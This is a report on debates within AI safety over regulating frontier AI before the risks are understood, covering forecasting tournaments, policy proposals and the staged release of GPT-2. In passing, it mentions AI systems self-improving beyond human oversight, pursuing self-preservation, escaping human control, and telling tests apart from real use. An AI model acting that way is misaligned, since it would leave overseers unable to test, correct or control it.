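# The dispute within AI safety over making policy before the risks are understood

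## What the dispute is about and who takes part

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders, campaigners and laboratory staff who do their work because they think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Many fear existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Their policy proposals mostly concern frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

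People in AI safety disagree about when to make policy. Some want governments to pass strict laws or halt AI development before anyone understands the danger well. Others also take the danger seriously, but expect rules written that early to rest on guesswork and be hard to undo. A third group would first use the law to learn more about the danger.

### A real danger and a justified rule

Arguments about AI policy often confuse whether the danger is real with whether a given rule is justified now. Someone can answer yes to one question and no to the other. Even if the danger is real, a rule may be unjustified because it applies to the wrong people or does more harm than it prevents.

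Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, is a good example. He previously worked at OpenAI, including when it released the language model GPT-2 in stages for fear of misuse. In *Import AI 375* (June 2024), an issue of his newsletter, he answered a critic who dismissed fears of runaway AI. Clark wrote that people do worry that AI systems will improve themselves too fast for humans to oversee, and that he saw nothing about the technology that makes this impossible. He also granted that significant regulation may be necessary if models keep improving as he expects.

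Yet in the same issue he said he disagreed with licences for AI development, measures that make it harder to deploy large open models, and a worldwide halt. He argued that people who correctly foresee a harm still tend to misjudge when it will arrive and how bad it will be. He also described policy as a ratchet, meaning that governments seldom give back the powers they receive. And he complained that some oversight schemes lack developed threat models, which are stated accounts of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what result. Anthropic would have to obey many of the rules Clark opposes, so he has an interest in the outcome, though that does not refute his argument.

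Surveys that show concern about AI are weak evidence of support for any particular law. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. A respondent who agreed could want a moratorium or no new law at all. The agreement may also be fairly shallow, since only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation.

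### The AI safety community and why it is divided

The label "AI safety" can cover much more than catastrophe. On the simplest account, AI safety is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this account appealing but argue that it fits poorly with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

The dispute over early policy takes place mostly within a narrower group. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces this group to three ideas: effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out how to do the most good), existential risk, and AI safety. These ideas spread through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts the technical safety field at about 600 full-time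 equivalents, when OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees. But the group has far more influence on policy than its size would suggest because, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), its members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. They also built much of their intellectual life outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that they may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

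Researchers in AI ethics, who mostly study harms that AI systems already cause, are not part of this community. In 2023, prominent safety advocates circulated open letters, including one that called for a pause in AI development. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts that nearly all the critics objected that the letters neglected present problems.

People with so much in common disagree about policy partly because some are surer than others about what will happen. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, aims to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. Its staff believe that misaligned smarter-than-human systems, those whose goals conflict with human interests, will kill everyone. To anyone that confident, the dangers of a powerful regulator look minor. Clark praised MIRI for stating its aim plainly, but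 he is much less sure what will happen and when, and to him a permanent grant of power looks like a serious drawback.

Members differ in how fast they expect particular capabilities to improve, and Clark thinks much of the difficulty of AI policy comes from this. They also differ in how they expect outsiders to react. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) asks the reader to imagine a senior policymaker who is already dealing with a land war, inflation and terrorist plots when an earnest young expert tells them that something like a god will arrive in two years. Clark doubts that people who bring such messages always realise how strange they sound.

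### What the proposals would commit society to

The proposals differ in how many choices they close off and how hard it would be for a later government to reopen them. These differences affect option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until people know more.

Voluntary promises by developers commit society to the least. These are usually if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have specified protections in place, or stop work, if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. Anthropic originally built its responsible scaling policy (RSP), its published policy on catastrophic risk, on such promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025. A company can rewrite its own framework. Governments can negotiate for better ones, but as Clark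 points out, the companies bring more people to the negotiations and have all the good information.

Reporting duties legally require developers to register models, document tests or notify the authorities of accidents, but otherwise leave them free to build what they like. Liability goes somewhat further by making developers pay for harm their models cause. It prescribes no design, but the threat of a lawsuit can change what a company releases. Licensing requires developers to get permission in advance, so an agency must have the power to refuse it.

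Limits on open model weights close off a whole way of distributing AI. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model without its developer's involvement. The most restrictive proposals are pauses, which range from a halt of a few months to the open-ended worldwide shutdown that MIRI seeks.

This order is rough, because a licence that nobody can obtain is more restrictive than a short pause. Inaction can also have irreversible effects, because developers cannot recall open weights after release, as Bengio and colleagues note. A later government could lift a restriction on release, although Clark, in his ratchet argument, doubts that governments lift restrictions once they have them.

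Many proposals also include a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. A threshold commits society to very little by itself, because its effect depends on the duty it triggers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that computation is a poor proxy for danger. They argue that a badly placed threshold causes some unnecessary paperwork if the duty is registration. Before using a threshold to ban certain uses, legislators need to compare the costs and benefits carefully and have a way to revise the threshold later.

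Casper and colleagues base their argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with an AI system, while process rules govern how developers work, for instance through a duty to document, test or report. They illustrate this with food: a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. A mistaken ban takes a harmless product off the shelves, whereas an unnecessary label adds only a small printing expense and still lets people know what they are eating. Casper and colleagues therefore conclude that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, but that it is a reason to go ahead with process rules.

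The two are not always easy to separate. A duty to test a model before release is a process rule, but if the law also requires the model to pass, the rule can keep a product off the market as a ban would.

### The evidence dilemma

Everyone in the dispute faces what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to harm from AI. The report by Bengio and colleagues, to which over 100 experts contributed, recommends no particular policy.

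The dilemma is more severe for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence for some harms, including those from AI-generated media. For risks that depend on future capabilities, they have to rely on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The evidence also does not necessarily improve with time, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

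The British scholar David Collingridge described a well-known earlier version of this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He observed that society can control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life, and that embedding also makes it hard to change.

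Collingridge's concern is that technology becomes harder to change over time, whereas Bengio and colleagues, when they warn against acting too early, are concerned that policy does. Much of the dispute within AI safety is about which of the two would be harder to undo.

Collingridge recommended ways out of his dilemma besides better prediction, including keeping several technical options open, making technologies more tolerant of error, and reducing the dogmatism of experts. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but engage rather little with the rest of his work.

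### Three positions

MIRI and the campaigners for a pause want to restrict AI development now. MIRI's staff believe that a misaligned system smarter than humans would kill everyone. If they are right, nobody would be left to learn from the first failure, so governments have to act before it happens. On this view, the weakness of present evidence is not reassuring, because decisive evidence might not arrive until the disaster itself.

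Others would hold back committal rules until the evidence is strong. Clark, who is part of the AI safety community, argued for this in 2024, writing that it is better to advocate a few ideas that look good in every plausible future than to bet on one forecast. Casper and colleagues collect statements from several outsiders who reach a similar conclusion for other reasons. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no past data for calibrating an estimate of catastrophic risk. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposes departing from existing regulation until people understand the marginal risk, meaning the risk an AI system adds to what people could already do without it. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), seventeen researchers ask that highly committal policy meet a high standard of evidence.

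Casper and colleagues want governments to pass laws first, as a way to get evidence about the risks. Developers hold much of the relevant information, and they have commercial and legal reasons not to record or disclose anything that might embarrass them. Their paper therefore lists fifteen goals for process rules, including model registration, independent risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. By its count in February 2025, the European Union had fully met nine of these goals. The United Kingdom and the United States had each fully met one, by setting up a government AI institute.

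Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take a similar position in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They count simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, alongside observed harms, and they recommend policies that generate more evidence.

These positions overlap more than the dispute suggests. Clark opposes licences, but he has argued since 2019 that governments should monitor the effects of AI and measure its capabilities. Rishi Bommasani co-wrote the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence and was later a lead writer of the California report. Bills also combine the approaches. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), describes a proposed US federal law that combines public safety frameworks and incident reports with an emergency power to order a shutdown. The bill would also permanently override state laws. Someone who wants evidence first could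 support the incident reports but object to the rest.

### Timeline, 2019 to autumn 2026

- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2 and at first withholds the full model.
- March 2023: An open letter calls for a pause in the training of the most powerful AI systems.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first responsible scaling policy.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
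- November 2023: Governments at the Bletchley Park summit commission an international scientific report on AI safety.
- March 2024: The European Parliament passes the EU AI Act.
- May 2024: Governments meet for a second AI summit, in Seoul.
- June 2024: Clark publishes his reassessment of GPT-2 and of AI policy.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on frontier model safety, and requests an expert report.
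- December 2024: South Korea's legislature passes its AI Basic Act.
- January 2025: President Trump revokes Executive Order 14110, and the first *International AI Safety Report* appears.
- February 2025: Governments meet for a third AI summit, in Paris.
- June 2025: The California expert group publishes its final report.
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
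- February 2026: The second *International AI Safety Report* sets out the evidence dilemma.
- By autumn 2026: A proposed US federal law would carry the approach of SB 53 to the national level.

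## Whether forecasts of catastrophe can justify a law

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so people who argue for early restrictions often cite probabilities. If AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction within a few decades, preventing that would be a top priority for any government. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has good grounds for such a number. They write from outside the AI safety community, but several people who forecast AI risk have replied to them.

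They object to governments using these forecasts of AI risk to restrict what people may do. They accept that people can put probabilities on unique events, and they do not object to the forecasts as academic work or as a help to private decisions.

### Three ways to justify a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, by deduction, or by asking for trust in a personal judgement.

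Induction means estimating from past cases. An insurer predicts a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock points out that a Greek exit from the eurozone could count as a failed negotiation or as a withdrawal from an international agreement. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for extinction by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. One reader of their essay suggested meetings between societies with unequal technology, such as the Spanish and the Aztecs.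 These might help predict what happens once AI systems are more capable than people and separate from them, but as the reader acknowledged, someone would still have to predict whether and when that will happen.

Deduction requires a reliable theory. Asteroids are the exceptional existential risk for which there is one. Researchers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from data on thousands of small ones. They can also use data from nuclear tests to calculate how big an impact would darken the skies for long enough to destroy agriculture. Some researchers have tried something similar for AI by assuming that a human-level system needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such assumptions much weaker than the ones about asteroids. Even if the assumptions were right, they would only help to predict when such a system will arrive, not whether people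 would lose control of it.

That leaves subjective probabilities, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Forecasters still need some inductive or deductive basis for these estimates, but they don't have to explain it. A good track record could be a reason to trust them anyway. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether success at predicting other things is good evidence that someone can predict extinction.

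### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor think that policymakers who act on a forecast must be able to explain it to the public, because people have to obey a law even if they do not trust the forecast behind it. They appeal to a principle of liberal democracy: if reasonable people can reject a belief, the state should not use it as grounds for restricting anyone's freedom. Their example is a restriction on open models, which would require the people and companies who would have benefited from those models to give them up because of a speculative future risk.

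This principle does not clearly favour leaving developers alone. If a company builds a system that might kill bystanders, the bystanders also bear the consequences of a controversial belief, that the system is safe enough. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who call for policies that restrict freedom. That view of government is defensible, but it is a moral premise. Someone who thinks governments are as responsible for the risks they permit as for the restrictions they impose could accept all of the essay's claims about probabilities and still support a restriction.

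### The tournament of 2022

The main evidence in the essay comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it the most elaborate and best-executed exercise of its kind. The 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to reward it, so FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting each other's forecasts.

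The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters said 1% or more, and their lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the chart. The AI experts' upper quartile was therefore at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile.

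Participants could earn money by persuading others, but discussion changed little: "Few minds were changed", according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

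For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute then brought together a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about the danger. The concerned participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Many of their disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

The experts may also not have been typical. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and roughly half of the experts dropped out. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that people who already worry about AI are more likely to make such forecasts. But it does not show whether they worry too much, since some may have joined the movement because they had studied the risks.

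The wording of a question can change people's estimates. In a separate survey of the public, FRI found that people gave estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds ("1 in so many") than when asked for percentages. One FRI employee expected the effect to be smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about these questions or about probabilities. Even a much smaller effect could account for much of the gap between 3% and 0.38%.

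### What forecasters have got wrong since

Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful about forecasts of milestones, such as a score on a benchmark or an effect on the economy. There are many milestones, so forecasters can build a track record. But they warn that people often define milestones too narrowly. The forecasting platform Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but it defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

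So far, forecasters have mostly expected AI milestones to come later than they did. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. On the four about how AI would do on academic tests, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

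The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel has had similar trouble. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* therefore described the median expert as "substantially underestimating" progress. The set had only fifteen problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, so this result would mean little on its own.

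METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by the time a human expert would need. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, FRI asked experts to forecast this measure for the best model at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3 hours and 24 minutes at an 80% success rate. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

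The panel has started to expect a larger impact from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took both the first survey and this one. They rated the impact they expect AI to have by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. In nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which FRI defined as affordable AI that outperforms even very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

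These errors weaken one reason for calm. Narayanan and Kapoor say that anyone who uses the tournament's numbers should use the superforecasters' low ones. But the superforecasters' predictions of AI progress were less accurate than the experts'. During the tournament, the superforecasters also more than quadrupled their estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI when FRI asked them to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would arrive by 2070. Forecasters who gave low estimates partly because they expected slow progress now have a reason to raise them.

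Fast progress in mathematics and programming does not show that AI systems would kill everyone, so it does not settle how much to raise the estimated risk. FRI found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views about long-term risks. Across those questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends. The results fit Clark's point about misjudged timing, but here participants expected developments too late.

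Pooling the forecasts helps with short-term questions, on which the group's median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. That may not carry over to extinction, because a group can share a bias. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) also suggests that experts make extreme errors so often that an average of their forecasts may never converge on a stable value, however many are included. Medians are less vulnerable to extreme errors, but they do not remove a shared bias.

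The Forecasting Research Institute has since added questions that can be resolved sooner. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey on smaller disasters caused by AI, losses from cybercrime, and when a major government will restrict the release of a model, as well as a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. The smaller events are closer to the milestones that Narayanan and Kapoor consider suitable for forecasting.

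### Can a track record reveal exaggerated fears?

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another puts it at one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that we cannot tell from the forecasters' track records which one to believe.

Two forecasters, F and G, predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both know the true probabilities. F always reports them, and G does too, except that G reports 1% for any event less likely than that. F is the better forecaster, but how many predictions would it take before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

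The number of predictions needed to detect a habit of overestimating very small risks depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Narayanan and Kapoor say detection would take about a hundred million predictions with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that such a habit is "simply empirically undetectable".

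A footnote gives their working, with ε standing for G's minimum of 0.01. F and G differ only on the events with the lowest true probabilities, which make up a fraction ε of the total. Averaged over all events, F's advantage is of the order of ε² with the log score and ε³ with the Brier score. Each forecaster's score on a single event has a variance of about 0.1, so chance shifts an average over N events by about √(0.1/N). For F's advantage to stand out from chance, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million) with the log score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) with the Brier score.

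These figures are so large because F and G predict different sets of events. One of them may get easier questions, and averaging out that luck takes a huge number of questions. A tester could avoid the problem by giving both forecasters the same questions.

The following recalculation is this report's own. If F and G answer the same questions, a tester can subtract one score from the other on each question. On 99% of the questions they give the same answer, so the difference is exactly zero. On the others, where the true probability p is below ε, there are two possibilities with the log score:

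- If the event happens, F scores worse than G by ln(ε/p).
- If it does not happen, F scores better by about ε − p.

Averaging over all values of p gives:

- F's average advantage per question: about ε²/4, or 0.000025
- Variance of the difference per question: also about ε²/4

For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the average advantage has to be 1.645 times its standard error. Therefore:

N ≈ 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000

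With the Brier score, the average advantage is about ε³/3 and the variance about ε⁴/3, so N ≈ 1.645² × 3/ε² ≈ 81,000. Both results are slightly too low because they were calculated using a bell curve, while the actual distribution of the total difference is lopsided, since only about five of the very unlikely events would happen in 100,000 questions. Correcting for this raises both figures by roughly a quarter, to roughly 100,000 questions. That is a thousand times fewer than Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for the log score and about ten million times fewer than their figure for the Brier score.

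In practice their point holds for ordinary track records, because the tournament had 172 questions and no human forecaster will answer 100,000. But "undetectable" is too strong, because a tester can also choose the questions. If every event on the list had a true probability below 1%, between 1,000 and 1,400 questions would be enough. Catching a gross exaggeration would take even fewer. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million, almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only 5% (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An organisation could run such a test, though it might struggle to find hundreds of unrelated rare events.

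A forecaster could pass the test and still be wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to someone with an excellent record of predicting elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would believe the announcement, since skill at predicting elections has little to do with aliens. Leading forecasting researchers also accept that their methods have limits here. When Nassim Taleb and others attacked superforecasting as a way to assess extreme risks, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that it was never meant for that purpose, but to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have an answer. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, write that forecasting tournaments are "misaligned" with the goal of producing actionable forecasts of existential risk.

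Narayanan and Kapoor also make a weaker argument, that scoring rules push estimates up. With the log score, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of zero gets an infinite penalty if it happens. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the high end of their range. But as they note in another footnote, the best strategy is to report the average of the range. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 2% should therefore report about 1%. This is the right number for calculating expected harm, even though it may look high.

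### Replies from people who work on forecasting

Molly Hickman defended rough probabilities in a reply to the essay. She worked at Metaculus at the time and had previously worked at FRI, where she co-wrote the paper on the tournament, so she was defending her own field. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future and that words express them less well than numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves wrote about what to do if the risk is "negligible", a word that different readers will interpret very differently.

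To show the value of numerical forecasts, she imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The worried person, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. The size of each change reflects how likely each person had thought the attack was.

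The sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it happens imply at least a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, which is ten times the sceptic's stated estimate. The error helps Hickman's case, because it shows that people can check whether numerical beliefs are consistent, even if nobody can check whether they are true. Nobody could have found the error if the sceptic had only said "extremely unlikely".

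Hickman also gives an example of a forecast that was useful before the event. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The community's estimate was 34% in mid-December, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers and commentators disagreed with each other. Russia invaded on 24 February. The example supports forecasting in general, but it does little to rebut Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that forecasting works for geopolitics. Forecasters could learn from earlier Russian attacks, and everyone knew the answer within three months.

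Her more relevant point is that a policymaker can learn from forecasts without trusting the final percentage. When people explain their estimates, they have to name the events that would change their minds, and a government can watch for those events. For example, it might ask forecasters what they would conclude if China took control of chip manufacturing in Taiwan.

Aryeh Englander, who researches methods for estimating AI risk, accepted much of the essay's criticism but applied it to the essay's own conclusion. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Englander asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk reliably.

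Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on advocates of restriction, but this answers only part of the objection. It gives a government a reason not to restrict people without good evidence, but it doesn't support the claim that restrictions would make extinction more likely. That claim is also a prediction about AI and existential risk, and it needs separate support, which they promised for a later essay.

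### How precise the number has to be

Policymakers do not always need an exact probability. In a separate discussion of how to estimate AI risk, Englander suggests that they start with the decision and ask at what level of risk they would choose differently. They can then collect the plausible estimates. If these all fall on the same side of that threshold, a more precise estimate would not change the decision. If they fall on both sides, more research may be worth paying for.

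The tournament's figures can illustrate this with some invented thresholds. If a rule is worth having when the chance of extinction by AI this century is above 0.1%, the median AI expert and the median superforecaster would both support it, because both put the risk higher than that despite their disagreement. If a rule is only worth having above 20%, even an AI expert at the upper quartile would reject it. But at a threshold of 2%, the two medians lead to different decisions, and a policymaker has to choose whom to believe. A real threshold can be calculated from the burdens a rule imposes and how much of the danger it removes.

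The thresholds also depend on how bad extinction is. If one counts all the future lives it would prevent, the loss is almost unlimited, so the threshold falls to nearly zero and almost any estimate justifies almost any measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal reward outweighs anything one gives up by believing. MIRI's case for a shutdown does not depend on this reasoning, since its staff think catastrophe is very likely. But even if one counts only the billions of people alive today, a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development, so it matters a great deal whether the 1% estimate has any basis.

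A threshold therefore makes the question easier but does not remove it. Saying that the risk is above 0.1% is still a claim about probability, and the forecaster who says one in a million would deny it. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Friedman and Zeckhauser, who argue that two forecasts with the same number can deserve different responses, depending on how sound the evidence is and whether reasonable people broadly agree. Forecasts of AI extinction do badly on both counts.

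Another problem, which a reader of the essay pointed out, is that a government needs to know how much a law would reduce the risk, not just how large the total risk is. For an asteroid, one can estimate the danger if nobody does anything and then the effect of trying to deflect it. With AI it is hard to say what "doing nothing" would mean, because companies already try to make their systems controllable to sell them. Two forecasters who both say 3% may be assuming quite different efforts by companies and governments, and may disagree about whether a new law would add anything.

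Some rules are worth having almost regardless of how likely catastrophe is. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the existential risk is negligible. Englander agrees but adds that policies should also do good if the risk is high. Incident reporting has a fair chance of meeting both conditions, because it could reveal fraud or cyberattacks even if AI never threatens humanity and give an early warning if it does.

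A long moratorium, by contrast, would be a very expensive mistake if the risk is negligible, so its supporters have to show that the risk is substantial. The tournament's 3% forecast is not enough to show this. They would have to give reasons that others can examine, such as a detailed threat model or test results from real systems.

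## Two warnings checked against later evidence: GPT-2 and biological weapons

Some warnings about AI are now old enough to compare with what happened. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model, GPT-2, for fear that people would misuse it. In 2023 several researchers argued that developers should not release the weights of certain future models, because the models might help someone make a biological weapon. Both warnings were claims about later systems based on thin evidence about existing ones, and people commonly argue for early AI rules this way.

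### What OpenAI feared in 2019

The first warning came in OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the blog post that introduced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion weights and learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI withheld the full model, its training data and its training code, but published a technical paper and a model about 8% as large.

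OpenAI imagined four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or fake social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. It did not say when or on what scale these would happen. It called its decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. Since other researchers could build a similar model, OpenAI hoped only to limit how many would do so at first, and to give people in AI more time to discuss the consequences.

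The evidence in the post was mainly text samples hand-picked by OpenAI. GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, but did poorly on technical ones and sometimes described fires burning under water. The samples showed that the model could write plausible prose, but not that anyone could use it to deceive people. Clark, who co-wrote the post, later conceded that OpenAI should have run more experiments. The company had warned about impersonation, for example, without testing it.

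Better evidence came over the following months. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI switched from withholding the model to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions. It released a version about a quarter of the full size that month and a half-size version in August. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the models.

Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged articles written with GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 articles, as someone running a disinformation campaign might, so the result does not show how convincing unselected text would be. OpenAI said in August that such findings made it more cautious. Other researchers showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

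OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, nine months after first announcing it. By then it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Readers also rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the version already available (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale), so OpenAI expected releasing the full model to add little danger.

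### What happened to the predictions

In his June 2024 retrospective, Clark wrote that everything on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better systems that came out far later. The effects also seemed less serious than he and his colleagues had expected. He thought the most disruptive use of language models was probably producing low-grade content to make money online, a use OpenAI had not listed.

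Clark thinks the error arose partly because OpenAI's staff asked what a malicious version of OpenAI would do with the technology. Few organisations have OpenAI's skill and money. Misuse became common only after products such as ChatGPT made language models easy for anyone to use.

This may explain why OpenAI expected events too early while the forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected them too late. The tournament's questions about mathematics and academic tests were about what AI systems would be able to do. OpenAI was predicting what people would do with the systems, which also depends on whether people have a convenient tool and a reason to use it. A forecaster can therefore underestimate how quickly capabilities will improve and still expect harm too soon.

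Clark also suspects that holding GPT-2 back encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. In one of his examples, *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues built their own version of the full model at Brown University and released it before OpenAI released the original. They wanted others to be able to build on the model, and subtitled their work "We Replicated GPT-2 Because You Can Too".

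But other groups followed OpenAI's example. The AI company Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who built a similar system called GROVER, at first kept its larger versions private. Clark includes GROVER among the copies that OpenAI's caution provoked, although its makers were cautious too. By August 2019, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, but nobody knows how many would have done so if OpenAI had published the full model at the start.

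Clark's argument about cost is stronger. He cites a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019, and roughly calculates that cheaper computation and better algorithms would have cut this to $250 five years later, a fall of about 65% a year. At that price, a hobbyist can afford to train the model that OpenAI withheld.

A more expensive model would take longer to become widely affordable. If its cost fell at the same rate, a model that takes $100 million to train today would cost $500,000 in five years and $50,000 in about seven. A law against models of a fixed capability would become harder to enforce each year as more people became able to make one. A delay of several years could still be worthwhile if governments used it to prepare.

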